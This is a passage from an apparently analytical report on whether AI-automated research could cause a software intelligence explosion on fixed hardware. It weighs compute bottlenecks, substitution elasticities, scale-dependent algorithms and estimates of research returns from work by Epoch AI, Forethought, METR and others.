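Epoch AI's researchers used this formula to argue against a software explosion. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used as an example Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With an elasticity that low, they wrote, an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient.

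In his 2025 reply for Forethought, Davidson calculated the maximum speed that such figures imply. With equal weights, an exponent of −0.4 means that software could never improve more than about 6 times faster than today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. At −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32 times. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits of about 2 to 100 times.

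Progress can still jump suddenly when its speed is limited. Suppose software has been improving threefold a year, and unlimited AI labour then raises research effort to its ceiling on the first day. Suppose also that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, as in the simplest case earlier. The table shows how much progress would follow, measured by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

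| Maximum speed-up | Progress in the first month | In the first three months | In the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 1.8 years |
| 32-fold | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 102-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |

With a 32-fold ceiling, two years of progress would take three months, which is sudden by the definition used here. Progress would then slow as improvements got harder to find, and by the end of the year software would be improving slightly more slowly than before the AI researchers arrived. This ceiling therefore allows a large jump but not an endless acceleration. A 5.7-fold ceiling hardly allows a large jump, because progress would return to its old pace once software had improved 5.7-fold. This may be what Epoch AI's researchers meant by fizzling out before a tenfold gain.

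These figures are for unlimited labour. With 1,000 times today's labour and an exponent of −0.2, the first three months would bring about 1.2 years of progress. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. If they took half the chips now used for experiments, the 32-fold ceiling would fall to 16-fold.

Davidson thought the true exponent was probably between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would start to hold back an explosion only in its later stages. He wrote that values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results already differ considerably at 1,000 times today's labour, where the formula gives 10 times today's research effort for an exponent of −0.2 and 32 times for an exponent of 0.

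He put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. But he was asking whether effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware, far more than the 36-fold software gain in the example with a 32-fold ceiling. A smaller jump should be more likely, and it could still be sudden.

### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies instead of factories. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

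Their method relies on changes in prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily do the work of researchers, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should have stayed the same. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

ln(compute / researchers) = σ × ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

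When compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, compute per researcher rises 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5, twofold if σ is 1, and sixfold if σ is 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They used financial statements for pay at DeepMind and at OpenAI in its early years, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. Their base model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

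They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In this second model, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, *x* would be 1,000. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

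The two models give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first model uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling, so companies appear to be switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of an experiment near full size, which was rising faster than pay. At recent rates, the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year while compute per dollar improves about 1.35-fold, so an experiment at a fixed fraction of full size costs three to four times more each year. If companies spend a larger share on compute even as these experiments get more expensive, they probably can't replace it with more research labour.

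The two results have opposite implications for an explosion. If σ is above one, an explosion requires the familiar condition that returns to software research exceed one. If σ is below one and the supply of experiments is fixed, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

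### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies seldom disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company and year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The figures given earlier suggest a very different ratio, since about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest went to other work. Much of what The Information counted as training probably went to models that OpenAI never released.

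A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes. But if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second model is more vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, a company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance the model is meant to measure.

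Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and prices.

| Data | Elasticity, base model | Elasticity, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but this is less true of the base model. With the other compute prices, its elasticity falls just below one, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below one. An elasticity of 0.89 would still matter little in practice, because with equal weights it allows a speed-up of more than 250 times.

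If the base model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed completely. This is evidence for the second model, although its data are worse. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

Davidson gave several reasons to expect compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in manufacturing. One is that a factory owner who hires twice as many workers can do little with them until new machines arrive, whereas researchers can change how they experiment. They can test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early, and think harder about which experiments to run. If they could abandon half of their experiments a third of the way through, they could start 1.5 times as many on the same chips.

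The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much extra labour would help. Small experiments would benefit most because writing the code accounts for most of their cost. Large experiments would benefit less because companies already remove most bugs at smaller scale and work hard to keep the chips busy. One researcher suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better could bring large gains. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much they could improve.

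Small experiments can also mislead. One interviewee said that training a model on human ratings of its answers might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that tested it only on the small models might have given up on one of the most useful methods of the period. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

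Davidson points out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. An explosion would then depend only on whether returns to software research exceed one.

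Making experiments more efficient does not make up for scarce compute if experiments have to keep up with the best models. An improvement that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the developer train a better model on its largest cluster, so an experiment on a model nearly that capable uses the same share of the chips as before. Whitfill and Wu's second model is based on this reasoning.

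Davidson replied that the number of such experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he saw no sign that it had. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly over those years. This suggests that extra labour made up for some of the missing experiments, but it doesn't show that a thousand times more labour could make up for the rest.

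He also objected to the economic estimates themselves:

- Most measure what happens within a year or so, and estimates over longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thought that fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- They come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many thousandfold.
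- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median employee.

The survey result is hard to reconcile with an exponent of −0.4. With that exponent, even unlimited superhuman labour could not exceed the speed-up that interviewees expected from better human researchers alone. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the low end of the interviewees' range was only a twofold speed-up.

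### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

A ceiling of 32 also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. A commenter on Davidson's reply illustrated the problem by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Applied to that world, the same formula would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers would work only a few times faster than Bob. Real AI companies already work far faster than that, so the formula means little unless one knows which input is scarcer at the start.

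Davidson replied that in Bob's world extra chips would be almost worthless, since he could not use the ones he had. Today's companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and their researchers still ask for more compute, so neither input is worthless now. That shows that both matter, but not that they matter equally. With an exponent of −0.2, the ceiling changes greatly with the weight on compute:

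| Weight on compute (γ) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| One third | 243-fold |
| One half | 32-fold |
| Two thirds | 7.6-fold |

A company's spending gives some idea of the weights on compute and labour, because a company that wants the most research for its money should spend more on the input that adds more. Ho and Whitfill (2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*) guess that compute takes 59–75% of AI companies' research spending. Those shares imply ceilings from about 14-fold, at 59%, down to 4-fold, at 75%. They also consider an elasticity of exactly one, where there is no ceiling. Even then, if software gains do not reduce the compute that experiments need, a two-thirds weight on compute cuts the returns to research to a third, which puts all of their central estimates of those returns below the level needed for an explosion.

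The commenter also said that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown at most about 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, labour should by now be so scarce that more chips would hardly help, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson agreed that this made a low elasticity of substitution less likely in the simple model, but thought it was weaker evidence against the model with full-size experiments, because the number of those has changed much less and so labour and experiments may have stayed roughly in balance.

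### Trials and surveys

An experiment could answer more of this question than another study of past spending. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they produce. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few companies have enough compute to test the largest runs. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

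In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for data on whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. Their ideal trial would give teams random amounts of both labour and compute, but it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of the human staff would cost less. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

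The answers to the survey might not reveal much, because different elasticities give very similar results for a doubling.

| Elasticity | Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 38% | 3.9-fold |
| 0.83 | 40% | 6-fold |
| 1 | 41% | 10-fold |

No manager could reliably tell a 38% gain from a 41% gain, yet a 38% gain implies a ceiling of 5.7-fold, while a 41% gain implies no ceiling. A useful trial would have to vary labour much more widely, which is easier with AI agents than with people.

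Several groups have tested how well AI agents use experimental compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a May 2026 paper, reran OpenAI's Codex agent on eight research topics with more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design, not compute, limited the agent's results. It also found that its automated reviewers scored papers more generously than human reviewers did.

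*MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five AI models a limited compute budget to improve the training of language models. Only GPT-5.4 improved its result, and it used little of the budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse. Better judgment would have helped these agents more than extra compute.

Newer models are much better at choosing experiments than older ones. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. If the chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, a gain of that size equals about 11 months of growth.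 The efficiency multiple for leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025.

This is direct evidence that better research labour can replace some experimental compute, but it applies to small experiments with quick results, not to those near the size of the largest training runs. The models' final scores relative to the experts have also improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn add that a 2.3-fold gain means reaching the same result in less than half the time on the same chip. It does not mean a developer could manage with half as many chips, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result, while extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

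None of these tests measures the elasticity. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, comes closer because experimenters can change an agent's total budget while keeping the research problem the same. The agent decides how to divide that budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. To measure the elasticity, experimenters would also have to vary AI labour separately from experimental compute.

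## Whether better algorithms still pay off when compute stops growing

Even if researchers could find good algorithms with few experiments, a sudden takeoff on existing chips would require those algorithms to work at today's scale. If they help mainly in larger training runs, developers have to wait for new chips to get most of the benefit.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the part of AI progress that growth in compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, from the economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain.

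The method needs a release date, a compute estimate and a test score for every model. Developers now publish little about their training compute, and new models soon get nearly full marks on older tests. With so little data, a single pair of models can give an absurd result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

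Estimates from larger samples mostly lie between threefold and 20-fold a year. They differ partly because they cover different parts of training. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures ability by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, so its figure includes some gains from later stages. In the Epoch AI article, Ho guesses at the gain from all training, including the stage that teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

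| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold (95%) | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9- to 37-fold (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80%) | All training |

All three count better training data as algorithmic progress. Millidge argues that data accounts for most of that progress (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025). Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Alibaba's later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its test scores. Some of the measured gain may therefore not carry over to other work.

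The usual estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If that is wrong, some of the estimated algorithmic progress came from making training runs larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without well-known improvements and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying their separate gains.

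They then trained two designs at many sizes: the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. For each design, the model's prediction error, above a minimum that no model can avoid, followed the curve

error = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's error falls faster, its advantage grows with scale. The two exponents imply that the factor by which it cuts the LSTM's compute is proportional to

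compute^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ compute^0.28

The advantage therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

A better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data also produced a gain that grew with scale. DeepMind published this rule, called Chinchilla scaling, in 2022 to correct one that OpenAI had published in 2020. The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues get by extending their results to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² operations.

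| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From OpenAI's 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total, 2012–2023 | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total gain is 2.1-fold a year. In runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period might be about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

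Measured progress can thus continue when nobody invents anything. If developers train the same kind of transformer every year and only make the run larger, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not rise relative to a standard transformer.

The exact figures are uncertain because the results for 2023 extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude from final experiments that took three days on eight old Nvidia chips. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, although the two gains that depend on scale would still make up most of it. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

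Newer methods may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain grows with scale. Reinforcement learning probably works better at scale too, because training can reward a model only if it sometimes succeeds at the task.

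### Two ways algorithms and compute could combine

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for AI ability, where *A* is the level of algorithms and *T* is training compute. In the usual one, algorithms and compute multiply:

ability = *A* × *T*

In the other, each improvement in algorithms needs a matching amount of compute:

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller, so algorithms beyond the level of compute add nothing.

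| Algorithms (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | Ability if the two multiply | Ability if algorithms need matching compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 140,000 | 19,600 |

With compute fixed at 10, improving algorithms from 10 to 1,000 raises ability a hundredfold under the first formula and not at all under the second. If the second formula were right, even millions of AI researchers could not cause a software intelligence explosion on existing chips.

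Their discoveries would still matter later, because unused algorithms accumulate as an overhang. Once that overhang exists, doubling compute quadruples ability, since the extra chips also make better algorithms usable. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, ability would grow 6.25-fold a year, which is fast but steady. But a developer that made one run 14 times larger by moving chips from other uses, as in the earlier example, would raise ability 196-fold at once. Strong scale-dependence therefore makes a software explosion less likely but a sudden reallocation of chips more dangerous.

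Real algorithms probably fall between these extremes. Forethought compared progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that had larger totals. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growth in compute, and about every 13 months in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer, so progress there would be much slower without another change of that size.

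Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress on fixed compute more directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public set of training data, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest size, newer data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes alone cut it 3.7-fold. Upgrading both improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year on ten fairly easy tests.

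At that rate, a developer with fixed chips would take about ten years to increase effective compute 100-fold, compared with about four years at threefold a year. Patel and Han did not study artificial data or training after the first stage, so the true rate may be higher. But they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer data too.

### Whether research would adapt

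Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company that didn't expect to get more chips would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. If so, past progress at fixed compute would understate what developers could achieve by focusing on such methods.

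Forethought's article suggests another reason for doubt. If each new scale of compute makes new algorithms useful, a freeze in compute at a much larger scale than today's might leave more to discover than an earlier freeze would have. The newest scale would also be the least explored when compute stopped growing, so software progress would probably slow gradually rather than stop at once.

Ho suggests that automated researchers might also cause an explosion largely through better data, by building better environments for reinforcement learning, if the gains from data depend less on scale. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks automated researchers could train models on different data and see which models do best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for new data would slow an explosion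 but not stop it from accelerating.

These are reasons to think progress could continue, but no one has shown that it would continue at the recent pace. Ho puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%, and he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into scale-dependence.

### A forecast for a compute slowdown

The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected that limits on compute would slow this growth somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

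Whitfill and colleagues tried to put a number on the slowdown. With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, their model is

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

The exponent of 0.454 comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. An exponent of 0.454 means that ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some sign of levelling off at the high end.

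The model then assumes that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute, so if all compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

To estimate the delay, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute grows near its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because AI reaches this harder milestone later and more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown. When they allowed for the levelling off in the data, the delay for even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

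Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that these forecasts can't be used to judge whether a software explosion will happen, because the assumption about experiments rules one out. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI researchers could multiply much faster than people. With chips fixed, the second version of the model gives

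growth in time horizon = 0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 × growth in research labour

The 0.95 is an estimate of the returns to research, and the 0.67 is the weight on labour. To keep horizons doubling every seven months, research labour would have to grow about 61-fold a year. No company could hire people that fast, but a developer that automated research might manage it for a year or two. Even that assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is one, and that new algorithms work as well without larger runs.

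### Cheaper models and better models

Progress seems much faster when measured by price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of using a model of a given ability may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the ability level. It also cites a study in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3.2-fold on another.

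Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware and from companies cutting their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove both effects by adjusting for falling hardware prices and looking only at open models, which anyone can download and offer as a service. That left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year.

Most of the remaining gain is in the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, attributes it mainly to distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, and estimates of training efficiency usually leave out that compute.

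Distillation lets a developer do the same thing with less compute, but it does not produce a model more capable than the developer's best large model. If the largest training runs stopped growing and nothing else improved, small models would approach the ability of the largest one, and further savings from distillation would run out.

Models that need less compute to run can still speed up research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, but this does not make each researcher more capable.

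The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run AI agents, mentioned earlier, comes from Epoch AI's calculation using chip sales and an index of chip performance. It amounts to 1.8 times more agent work for each unit of computing, but this gain comes from better hardware rather than better software, so it would end if companies stopped installing new chips.

A small project called nanochat shows how one efficiency figure can combine several causes. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The forum post's rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving is sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of particular chips and eightfold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is the saving in reaching GPT-2's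 level, so it is weak evidence of how much the largest models could improve on a fixed supply of chips.

Comparisons at equal training compute are more useful for that question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad knowledge test, and Ho estimates from this test that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. In February 2026, Ho also observed that AI abilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a likelier explanation than algorithms that need scale. This is the best evidence that developers can do more with the same compute, although some of the new data may have come from larger models.

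### Chinese developers as a test

American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so their progress might show how well software can make up for a lack of compute. Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Yet the best open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

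Suppose a Chinese developer had software as good as the American leaders', but its largest training run used only 7% as much compute. If software improved tenfold a year, the developer would match the leaders' current model in about 14 months. If software improved threefold a year, it would take about 29 months. To be only four months behind, the developer would need about 46% of the leaders' compute at the faster rate and 69% at the slower one.

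The short gap therefore suggests that the largest Chinese runs are closer in size to American ones than a comparison of data centers implies, that Chinese software is better, or that Chinese developers get help from American models. The runs could be closer in size because a company can put a larger share of its chips into final runs, as MiniMax appears to do. The three explanations are hard to separate because no one outside the companies has reliable figures for the compute of recent models.

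If better algorithms helped only at the largest scale, developers with less compute should fall steadily further behind. The gap between open and closed models has widened only slightly since October 2025. That would be good evidence that algorithmic gains don't depend strongly on scale if Chinese developers worked independently, but at least some of them learn from American models, as MiniMax did from Claude. Ho thinks this practice, called distillation, may also help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months and with less training compute, though he notes the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is not the whole explanation.

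Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have already tested in larger runs. A leading developer whose compute stopped growing would have neither a stronger model to learn from nor a larger company's experiments to copy.

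## Whether software progress would feed on itself, and for how long

Even if AI researchers can manage with few experiments and their algorithms work at today's scale, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if *r* is above one. Published estimates of *r* include 0.83 and 1.89. At 0.83, doubling cumulative research effort makes software about 1.8 times more efficient, which adds too little AI labour to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work. At 1.89, the same doubling makes software 3.7 times more efficient.

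### Estimates of *r*

Software progress is unusually well documented in chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. It converts gains in playing strength into efficiency gains, counting about 99 rating points as equal to a doubling of computing speed. It measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Its best estimate of *r* is 0.83.

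For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they combined with the number of people publishing on the subject and some broad starting assumptions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 from computer vision, the field that teaches programs to recognise images. Ho and Whitfill's estimate is higher for language models than for vision.

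| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
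| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Seven of the eight central values are above one, but only two of the ranges lie entirely above it. One of those two is for language models, the software that matters most here. But that estimate falls below one if experimental compute counts as a research input and software gains do not reduce the need for it.

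The estimate of *r* also depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23% a year, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. Division works only once progress has settled into a steady rate. In a young project with easy gains left, efficiency can grow quickly even if effort stays the same, and dividing would wrongly count those gains as the result of growing effort.

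For the other four kinds of software, division overstated *r* by only 1% to 40%. This is less reassuring because one starting assumption behind those estimates was that steady growth is typical.

Another problem is deciding what counts as effort. A study of chess programs could count the people working on the best ones or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes *r* look smaller. The Stockfish figure uses the number of tests, which are closer to experiments than to hours of human thought, so it may be a better guide to the value of adding experiments than of adding researchers.

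The data may not even show that research effort leads to progress. When Erdil and colleagues applied their method to the whole American economy, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for the chess engine Stockfish, but they warn that people may also work harder on a project when it is going well.

### Why efficiency alone is not enough

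These estimates treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output above what the human researchers could produce alone by a factor of at most

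1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Largest possible increase in research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6-fold |
| 90% | 370-fold |
| 99% | 130,000-fold |

Greater capability raises this limit, but with a fixed number of chips, only greater efficiency supplies the AI labour to approach it. Tadepalli defines efficiency returns as the number of times AI labour doubles with each doubling of cumulative research, and capability returns as the number of times the limit doubles. An explosion requires both to be above one.

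### How Tadepalli estimates the two returns

The efficiency returns are much like *r*, but Tadepalli focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Because the data are poor, he averages four estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| What became more efficient | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
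| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |

The average is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the same scale, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

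The result depends heavily on the source. The science-question estimate alone would give 1.36, while the one that excludes gains from scale would give only 0.1. Tadepalli also considers counting experimental compute as a research input, which would raise the growth of effort to 1.15 and lower the returns to 0.8.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

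Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to software, because compute would stay fixed in a software explosion. The calculation is then

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer. Without rounding, the result is 3.45.

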